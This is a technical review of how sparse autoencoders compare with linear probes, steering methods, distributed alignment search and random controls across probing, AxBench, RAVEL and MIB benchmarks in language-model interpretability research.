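In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels, who had wanted SAEs to win, write that promising SAE results kept disappearing once they found a better baseline. For instance, some apparent wins on noisy datasets vanished when they chose methods by validation score instead of test score.

To check Anthropic's result, they gave the ordinary probe a way to combine tokens that suits raw activations:

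score = a₁(v·h₁) + a₂(v·h₂) + … + aₜ(v·hₜ)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations at token i, and v is the list of weights of an ordinary linear probe, applied at every token. The weights a₁ to aₜ are positive and add up to 1. The classifier computes them from a second learned list, q, so that tokens with a higher q·hᵢ get more weight. In the example with two activations, the classifier can put most of its weight on the token (2, 0) and detect the concept that max-pooling had hidden.

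When both sides used only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling the latents raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also pool and both sides' pooling was chosen by validation score. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of the 46 datasets in the results table, although the text mentions 60. If that is right, max-pooling added eight wins for the SAE probes and the better baseline removed five. The numbers are small, but they are enough to show that most of the apparent gain came from pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried turning latents on or off at a threshold, as Gallifant and colleagues had, and this made the SAE probes worse.

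The SAEs did better at finding mistakes in datasets. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent activated on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the labels were in fact ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression trained on the original labels also identified many of the errors.

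However, on the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because the SAE's training used no labels, so the latent could not learn to reproduce the errors. All the classifiers had about the same overall accuracy on the corrected labels, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences that were originally labelled correctly.

Another dataset's task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. The best latent responded mostly to punctuation, which led Kantamneni and Engels to discover that the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They later ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it, too, responded most to punctuation. Still, they found the SAE much more convenient, since public tools already describe what many of its latents respond to. They also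 expect the ordinary-probe method to miss a misleading pattern that is only the second or third most important.

Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as one data point and probing as a proxy for usefulness. They acknowledge that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might help a probe only slightly. A reader of their blog post went further and argued that even an ideal SAE could do worse than an ordinary probe on this test. Whether one sentence follows from another may depend on hundreds of weak clues. An ordinary probe can combine them freely, but an SAE probe has only k latents. The results are therefore much better evidence about how well SAEs work as classifiers than about whether latents correspond to real concepts in the model.

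### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested SAEs on a single practical problem, detecting prompts with harmful intent. These included prompts with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safety training. The team expected a probe on a few SAE latents to ignore accidental patterns and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

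The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset, harmless ones from another, and four kinds of jailbreak. The 3,850 examples in the final test came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks. Both sets included harmless prompts that looked harmful. For instance, some training prompts asked the model to count the words in a harmful request, and some test prompts asked for synonyms of a harmful request's key words.

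The ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. One using about 20 latents could, and it did well on new examples of the same kind but noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too few conversations, but fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap.

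They also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of the original activations h. This lowered the AUC by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after fine-tuning. These probes could use the whole reconstruction, so the loss on unfamiliar prompts came from information the SAE had discarded, not from a shortage of latents.

The ordinary probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for SAE probes to do better, so this task could reveal a weakness in them but hardly an advantage. The ordinary probe also benefited from the SAEs. In an early version of the training data, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the team noticed this because one of the best SAE latents responded to question marks. They removed this and other accidental differences before training either kind of probe.

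Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Combined with negative results from other groups, the results led them to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though they still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour in models. They could not tell why the SAE probes had failed. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have failed.

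### Shaped SAEs and the limit on features

Kantamneni and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs might do better. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) tried two changes on the smaller model Gemma-2-2B. First, they removed the directions in the activations that have little average effect on the model's output, keeping 1,536 of 2,304. Second, they built a new SAE that applies a learned linear transformation, then uses the same dictionary entries both to detect patterns and to reconstruct the activations.

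SAEBench, a public set of benchmarks for SAEs, includes a probing test with 36 tasks drawn from eight datasets. On that test, the new SAEs clearly beat existing ones of the same size at both layers tested. On the 113 datasets, they were only marginally better, and an older design called the Matryoshka SAE beat them in one comparison. Noroozi and colleagues nevertheless write that improved SAEs, including their own, "have addressed these objections" from the 2025 study.

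The experiments don't support the claim that SAEs classify better than ordinary probes. They used the 113 datasets only in the standard condition, without scarce data, noise or distribution shift. They also limited the number of features in each probe, so probes on raw activations could use only a few of the model's 2,304 coordinates, while the logistic regression that beat SAEs in 2025 used all of them. A single coordinate rarely corresponds to a concept, so this limit hurts raw activations far more than SAE latents, much as max-pooling did. The limit makes sense if a person is going to read the features, but a comparison under it can't show which method classifies better.

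### Searching for concepts nobody has named

Comparing classifiers on given labels also gives the probe a home-field advantage, because a probe is trained only to predict those labels. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this point to defend SAEs. They argue that the negative results come from tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance, such as detecting it or making a model write about it, and that SAEs should be better at finding concepts that nobody has specified. Such a concept may be an ordinary one. For example, a researcher knows what surprise is, but may not know that it makes people click on headlines.

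Errors also matter less in discovery. A latent that misses half of the surprising headlines is a poor classifier, but it can still give a researcher the idea to test surprise. The researcher can then label the headlines for surprise and check whether the surprising ones get more clicks, without using the SAE again.

The argument explains why losing to a probe does not necessarily make SAEs useless, but they still have to outperform other ways of discovering concepts. An ordinary probe can sometimes help with discovery too. Researchers found a punctuation pattern in the ChatGPT dataset by examining what a probe responded to, even though nobody had trained it to detect punctuation. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important in practice.

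A suitable test would use concepts that the experimenter knows but that are not given to the methods. Every method would get the same data, propose the same number of concepts and use the same language model to describe them. The experimenter would then check the proposed concepts on new examples. Researchers have run several similar tests, comparing different sets of methods.

Peng and colleagues cite an experiment by Movva (also an author of the defence) and others, who trained SAEs on representations of texts and looked for latents that predicted an outcome, such as clicks on headlines. The SAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic models (which group words that occur together) or counts of short phrases. Human raters also found the SAEs' hypotheses more helpful. As Peng and colleagues describe it, the comparison doesn't include the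 method that had caught up with SAEs on the ChatGPT data, in which a language model describes an ordinary probe's strongest examples.

Other results point the same way:

- Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for differences between the writing of different language models. Hypotheses from SAEs held up more often than those from language models when the comparison involved many models, and about equally often otherwise.
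- *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) withheld the labels of objects in photographs during training, then checked which methods had found them. SAEs did better than older unsupervised methods such as PCA and k-means clustering. The check looks for one latent per object, which favours methods that learn separate concepts, but that is also what a user would want.
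- Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, report more coherent topics from SAEs than from strong baselines.

The strongest challenge so far comes from *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026). Its system, HARP, uses no trained dictionary and instead stores 26 million activations with their surrounding text. Given a new activation, a language model searches for the most similar stored ones, proposes a concept their texts share, subtracts it and searches again. The task was to name five main concepts in the average activation of a passage, drawn from either Wikipedia or summaries of American bills. On both datasets, HARP's concepts covered more of the content than those of a ready-made SAE.

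HARP did badly on the bills at first because its database contained few legal documents. Balasubramanian and Feizi then added some, but they gave the SAE no extra legal training. Being able to add documents easily is an advantage of HARP, but they did not test SAEs like those of Movva and others, who had trained a separate one for each dataset.

Another of their experiments, closer to the ideal test, used 20 models, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Every method had to guess the word from the activations. HARP was right or close in 73% of cases and the SAE in 51%. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 80%. SAEs do well against older discovery methods, but this test doesn't support the claim that they are the best tool for discovery.

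Kantamneni and Engels suggest a contest that would suit both sides, in which people get a short time to investigate a series of problems with either SAEs or ordinary methods. The contest would take into account the convenience they noticed in their own work, but they have not run it.

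## Concept and causal benchmarks that draw on one contestant's labels or objective

A classifier can show that a model's activations contain a concept, but researchers also want to know whether changing the concept changes the output. AxBench tests how well each method makes a language model write about a given concept, and it takes the concepts from the published labels of SAE latents. RAVEL and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) test how well each method swaps a concept between two inputs, and one of the methods compared is trained on such swaps.

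### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares about a dozen methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with two layers per model and 500 concepts per layer. In the detection task, a method scores how strongly a text expresses a concept. In the steering task, the method has to make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

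Most of the methods represent a concept as a direction w in the activations h. They detect it by computing w·h and steer by adding a multiple of w at every token:

h → h + αw

The methods differ in where w comes from. Difference of means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. A linear probe uses its classifier weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains one direction for both detection and steering. An SAE uses a latent's encoder weights for detection and its dictionary entry for steering. The comparison also included three kinds of fine-tuning and a prompting method, in which GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction telling Gemma to bring up the concept.

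GPT-4o-mini then rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a reply to AxBench, describes a model that correctly translated "good evening" into French with an "alcohol" latent turned up, then advised the user to drink responsibly. The response scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. With a "China" latent turned up, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. That response scored 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was also 0.

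These are the main AxBench results, averaged over the four layers. Detection scores are AUCs.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three kinds) | – | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
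| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Wu and colleagues conclude that SAEs are not competitive on either task.

### What the SAE labels gave and what they cost

The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a public website with short descriptions of SAE latents, which language models wrote after reading the texts that activate them. Wu and colleagues used the descriptions of latents in the same SAEs they tested, to make the comparison fair to SAEs. This should have helped the SAEs, because every concept on the list had a latent that supposedly represented it. A list from a dictionary or an encyclopedia would probably have included concepts the SAEs had never learned.

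But a wrong description hurts only the SAE. Suppose a latent responds to river banks and Neuronpedia describes it as "banking". The benchmark generates texts about finance, and the latent fails to detect them, although it detects river banks perfectly. The other methods learn the concept from the finance texts, so the mistake doesn't affect them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' poor results are partly due to the descriptions, which tend to be about particular words and miss more abstract patterns.

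Difference of means, the probe and ReFT-r1 also each got 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without, while the plain SAE got none. When Wu and colleagues used these examples to pick the SAE latent that best separated the two halves, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. This closed about nine tenths of its original 0.247 gap to difference of means. So most of the SAE's deficit in detection came from how the experimenters chose the latent, not from a lack of suitable latents in the dictionary.

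Some of the benefit of having examples may have nothing to do with concepts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts that contained the concept and Gemma wrote the ones that did not, so a method with examples could do fairly well by learning to tell the two models' writing apart. The test set made this harder by including GPT-4o-mini texts that used a related word in a different sense. Even so, a classifier that only counted words, and never used Gemma's activations, scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute its success to statistical quirks of generated text.

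The steering results are harder to explain by access to examples. The latents chosen with examples steered slightly worse than those chosen by label, and the linear probe, which had the same examples, did worse than either. A direction can separate texts well without being one the model uses when it generates text. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best for producing it.

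ReFT-r1 and fine-tuning had an advantage in steering because their training resembled the test. Both learn to make the model produce answers like those GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and GPT-4o-mini also judged the results. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair competitor, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable if the question is which method best captures a model's internal concepts, but someone who just wants Gemma to mention a bridge can use prompting, which works much better than an SAE.

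The small lead of difference of means over SAEs, 0.239 against 0.165, is harder to explain. Difference of means had examples but did not train on steering. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs were also at a disadvantage because they were trained on the base model but had to steer the chat version. However, they also trailed on the 9B model, where at least one of the SAEs was trained on the chat version.

### Choosing latents that affect the output

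In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that respond to something in the input from latents that push the model towards certain words. One latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 responded strongly to the word "primary". When they amplified it, the model eventually repeated "school school school", as though it had just read "primary", instead of writing about primary things. Amplifying a latent for "hair" in a later layer produced sentences about a girl whose hair was a mess.

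To find latents of the second sort, Arad and colleagues first project a latent's dictionary entry onto the model's vocabulary, which gives the 20 words it should promote. They then run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the latent turned up. The output score is the increase in

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

for the highest-ranked of those words. It requires no examples of the concept and only one extra run of the model. High scores are common in the last third of the layers and rare in the first half.

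They applied this filter to the AxBench concepts for Gemma 2 9B. The first three rows below show scores for SAEs, and the last three show the scores Wu and colleagues had reported for other methods.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
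| LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

With the filter, SAEs overtake ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and come fairly close at layer 20. Prompting still scores about twice as high. But at layer 31, Arad and colleagues' rerun had already raised the SAE score by 0.247 before any filtering, and the filter added only 0.083. At layer 20, the rerun added 0.102 and the filter added 0.253.

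Unlike AxBench, the rerun used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, and its instructions were also different. Arad and colleagues suggest that one or both of these changes may explain the higher scores. They also averaged the ratings in a different order. AxBench, as Jørgensen and Hansen describe it, calculates the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results, whereas Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over five answers before calculating the harmonic mean. Suppose two answers are both fluent, but one has the concept and ignores the instruction, while the other follows the instruction and lacks the concept. Each answer scores 0 in AxBench, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, and it raises scores most when a method rarely achieves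 all three in the same answer.

Arad and colleagues did not rerun the other methods, so the table compares scores from two different tests. ReFT-r1 might well have gained from the new judge and averaging. The filtered SAE scores also cover only the concepts whose latents passed, whereas the other methods' scores cover all 500. A fair ranking would score ReFT-r1 on the surviving concepts as well. In a separate experiment on latents from every layer, a much looser threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60% of them. The filter is useful because it shows users in advance that a latent won't work, but someone who needs a rejected concept still has to use another method.

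### New labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the Neuronpedia descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that users gave their own questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics. For every latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

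On several forums, SAE steering of Gemma 2 9B came roughly level with the LoRA scores from AxBench, which are about 0.6. It remained below prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions, the results were close to those in AxBench, so a more generous judge is unlikely to explain this improvement. The latents they had selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their old descriptions. Part of the gain therefore came from picking better latents, and the output score contributed little of it. (They present choosing the steering strength separately for each latent as another change, but Wu and colleagues had already chosen it separately for each concept.)

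However, the new concepts were probably easier. Prompting also scored higher on them, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is simpler than a typical Neuronpedia description. The LoRA scores come from AxBench's concepts, and nobody trained LoRA on the Stack Exchange ones. The SAE also influences the list of concepts more than it did in AxBench, since a tag is included only if some latent matches it unusually well. Removing this advantage would require choosing the tags first, giving every method the same posts, and including in the results the tags for which the SAE has no good latent.

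The method also failed on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs. I think the two replies are good evidence that AxBench underestimated what the best SAE latents can do, at least on Gemma. They don't establish that SAEs steer as well as fine-tuning, and neither shows them steering nearly as well as prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge made mistakes. A "cavalry" latent made the model write about a hungry horse when the instruction had mentioned only a chicken, yet the judge gave the text 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher ratings than the judge, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured a particular method.

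### Swapping Tokyo into Paris

Other benchmarks avoid the need for a judge by using questions with known answers. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test whether a method can find the part of a model's activations that carries one attribute of something, such as the continent a city is in, and no others. The test is called an interchange intervention and works as follows:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save its activations at the last token of "Tokyo", at some layer.
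2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and pause at the same layer, at the last token of "Paris".
3. Translate both sets of activations into the method's own features, for example SAE latents.
4. Replace the features that supposedly carry the continent with Tokyo's, keep the rest of Paris's, and translate back.
5. Let the model finish. If it answers "Asia" instead of "Europe", the features carry the continent.

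The experimenter then does the same with "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French, because only the continent has changed. If it becomes Japanese, the features carry the language too. Huang and colleagues call the success rate Cause on the first kind of question and Iso on the second, and they average the two to get the final score.

This score depends on how the model uses the information, unlike a probe's accuracy. However, a method that swaps nothing still gets a final score of about 50%. Its Cause score is near zero, but its Iso score is nearly 100% because the model already answered the test questions correctly.

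### A method that trains on the swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a few directions in the activations, at right angles to each other, along which to make the swap. If u is one such direction of length 1, h₁ the activations for Paris and h₂ those for Tokyo, the new activations are

h₁ + (u·h₂ − u·h₁)u

For example, let h₁ = (5, 0) for Paris, h₂ = (0, 10) for Tokyo and u = (0.6, 0.8). Paris has 3 units along u and Tokyo has 8, so the swap adds 5u to h₁ and gives (8, 4). Both neurons' values change, but the vector moves only along u. DAS starts with random directions and adjusts them until swaps on training examples make the model give the intended answer, which is also what the test measures.

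An SAE learns its latents without any swaps, and raw neurons are the model's own activations, so both need a separate method for choosing which latents or neurons to swap. In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues chose the SAE latents with a classifier that predicted the attribute from them. For neurons, they trained a mask, a set of on-off switches, on the swaps themselves. They ran all the experiments on Llama 2 7B, with five types of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations). The results are percentages on held-out data, where either the entities or the wording of the prompts were new.

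| Method | Training signal for choosing or building features | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | attribute labels, for choosing only | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | swaps that should change the answer | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | swaps that should change the answer | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | both kinds of swap | 60.1 | 65.6 |

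The ranking closely follows how much each method's training resembles the test, and Huang and colleagues call it unsurprising that more supervision gives better results. The SAE scores slightly below the 50% that a method could get by swapping nothing. This may be partly because its reconstruction is imperfect, so converting the activations into latents and back can disturb the model even without a swap.

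The last two rows come close to a direct measurement of home-field advantage. DAS trains only on swaps that should change the answer, which is the Cause half of the score. Huang and colleagues' multi-task DAS adds the Iso half to the training objective and otherwise learns the same kind of directions. This raised the score by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 on new prompts. By comparison, DAS led the SAE by 7.9 and 10.5 points on the same two tests.

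### What held-out data can and cannot remove

These gains all appeared on held-out data, so testing on held-out data evidently does not remove the advantage of training on the scored objective. It does rule out the simpler problem of memorisation, because DAS would have failed on new cities if it had only learned a list of cities and their continents. The smaller gain on new entities suggests that familiarity with the entities may account for part of the improvement from multi-task training, although the two test sets may also differ in difficulty.

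Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, give an example of an error that more data of the same kind would not have caught. They looked for the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so a 1 carries over to the tens. Replacing that carry with the 0 from 30 + 47 should make a model that adds this way answer 32 instead of 42. DAS seemed to find the carry in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B when the two sums in each pair differed only in the carry. But in those pairs the carry also determined the tens digit of the answer, and DAS had probably found that digit. The error showed up on randomly chosen pairs, where DAS failed completely.

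On the same task, DAS averaged 31% for the carry on Gemma 2 2B, no better than the 32% or 33% of the methods that used masks. This gives some reassurance about DAS, because training on swaps evidently can't produce a high score when the model has no carry variable or stores it in a form that DAS can't represent.

Training on the swap is a sensible way to look for a variable that the model uses, because a successful swap is good evidence of having found it. But the score is misleading when treated as a contest between DAS and methods that had to find their features without knowing which variable mattered. Mueller and colleagues avoid this in their discussion, where they call DAS's win "not surprising" and describe its score as a skyline, an upper mark against which to measure unsupervised methods.

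It is not a fixed upper limit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on MIB, methods that used non-linear functions in training improved substantially on the benchmark's earlier results. A more flexible method can represent variables that linear directions miss, but it also has more ways to fit the training swaps.

### Raw neurons against SAE latents

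MIB's comparison of SAE latents with neurons is fairer than the one with DAS. Neither set of features had learned from swaps, and the researchers trained masks on swaps to choose from both sets, unlike in RAVEL. The scores below are percentages of swaps that gave the expected answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Position" is the place of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

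| | Position, science questions (Gemma 2 2B) | Position, simple questions (Llama 3.1 8B) | Continent of a city (Gemma 2 2B) | Carry (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 77 (91) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 63 (80) | 66 (73) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over SAE latents | 54 (70) | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation vector | 43 (74) | 46 (68) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

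On average over layers, neurons beat SAE latents in all four columns, by between 2 and 9 points. This is better evidence against SAEs than DAS's lead is, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons for locating known variables. (The people involved don't divide neatly into two camps. Geiger helped develop DAS and co-wrote AxBench, RAVEL and MIB, while Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who defended SAE steering, also worked on MIB.)

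MIB's handling of reconstruction error still counts against the SAE. An SAE does not reconstruct activations perfectly, so MIB adds the missing part back from the original input. In the Paris example, anything the SAE failed to capture about Paris would stay in place during the swap. This probably explains some of the SAE's losses on an easier variable, the letter of the answer. Swapping the whole activation vector at the last layer and token must change the letter. On Gemma, that baseline reached 100% at its best layer and neurons reached 99%, but SAE latents reached only 89%. Losing information is a real weakness of SAEs, but a different one from having latents that mix up several concepts.

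The masks also carried no penalty for size, so a mask could select any number of neurons without lowering its score, as long as the swap worked. People train SAEs to get a few latents that they can read and name, but MIB's scoring doesn't take this into account. An explanation made of a thousand neurons could win this comparison even though nobody could read it.

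## Sparse autoencoders compared with random versions of themselves

On RAVEL, a method that swaps nothing scores about 50%, so a score of 55% is only about five points better than doing nothing. Most measures of SAEs have no such obvious baseline. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, one may match a concept by chance. To learn how much of a score comes from training, researchers have to run the same test on an untrained SAE, much as Christiansen and colleagues scored random subgraphs alongside the explanations of graph networks.

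### Freezing half of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three controls, each with part of the SAE held at or near random values:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary entries stay at random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
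- Soft-frozen decoder: each dictionary entry can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.

They trained these controls and ordinary SAEs on the same activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents each. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest latents across a batch of tokens. Reconstruction is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one or five latents most associated with a concept, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing is the RAVEL score when a trained mask chooses which latents to swap.

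| | Reconstruction | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Another test measured how easily a language model can describe the latents. GPT-4o-mini read the texts that activated a latent most and wrote a description of it. A second copy used that description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate the latent, when half of them did. The interpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions. Trained latents averaged 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.88. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7. The best latents from the controls had descriptions as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of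 individuals".

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues write that the controls match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these figures come from different controls, and no single control matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder did best of the controls on probing but much worse than the trained SAE on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder tied with the trained SAE on editing but did much worse on probing. Across two SAE designs, three layers and five versions of the controls, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

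Some of the ties on editing also mean little. At a later layer of Gemma and a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the controls between 0.48 and 0.52. Swapping nothing would score about 0.5, so most likely none of the SAEs could edit much at either layer.

### How much the controls had learned

None of the three controls has learned nothing, and the soft-frozen decoder has the most freedom. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any of its latents is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that it must work by combining nearly random directions. But the calculation concerns an exact match. If r is a latent's starting direction, the rule allows it to become

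w = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random r is almost at right angles to any given feature, so u can point almost exactly at that feature. The latent's cosine with the feature is then about 0.6. By luck alone, the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a good deal about a feature, and its strong scores are weak evidence that learning is unnecessary.

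Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the highest possible cosine to about 0.3. The causal editing score then fell from 0.728 to 0.681, and the one-latent probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. These losses are small for such a tight limit, so the measures seem insensitive to how well the dictionary entries align with features.

For probing and interpretability scores, the frozen decoder is a less relevant control than the frozen encoder. Both scores depend only on when each latent activates, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was still trained when the decoder was frozen. The decoder's random directions were also drawn to match the overall spread of real activations, so they contained some information about the data. The SAE with a frozen encoder trailed the trained SAE by 0.083 with one latent and 0.118 with five.

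Even so, the frozen encoder scored 0.638, well above the 0.5 that guessing would give. Its improvement over guessing was 0.138, about three fifths of the trained SAE's 0.221. Someone who saw only the trained SAE's score of 0.721 would probably credit its training with the whole improvement.

### Recovering features that the experimenters planted

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained SAEs with the same number of latents, about 20 of them active at a time, and checked whether each original direction had a close match in the dictionary.

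When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs reproduced about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every token, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

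This is good evidence that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. It is weaker evidence against SAEs as such, because one design did much better than the rest under the same conditions. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's success is peculiar to the artificial data, since frozen versions of TopK also scored close to the trained one on real activations. However, that inference relies on the same measures whose ability to detect true features they dispute. (Korznikov and Galichin have also developed an SAE design of their own.)

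### Training an SAE on a random model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They used Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For some versions, they used the weights from before training. For others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input). They then trained ordinary SAEs on every version.

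Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 latents from each SAE and judged, from each description, whether marked words in new texts activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. In a further control, each occurrence of a token got its own random embedding. Scores then fell to about chance, which shows that Llama was not simply approving every description.

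A random network still receives real text. The word "file" starts as the same list of numbers each time, and the network's random layers transform it without erasing it. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "file" in an untrained network, and "activates on the word file" is an easy description to write and check. A reply in the online forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* gives this as the likely reason for the similar scores. It also quotes a 2023 Anthropic experiment in which an SAE trained on a random one-layer model found many latents for single words, but the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

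Heap and colleagues found that the trained and random models do differ in the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens. A latent that responds only to "file" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later latents represent more abstract things. In the random models, it mostly stayed low. A latent that responded to tokens at random would also have high entropy, as the control with random embeddings did, so entropy isn't a direct measure of abstraction.

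The gap in interpretability scores was also wider in small models than in large ones, and earlier work on chess-playing models had found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues accordingly conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs find something extra in trained models, without claiming that they find nothing extra.

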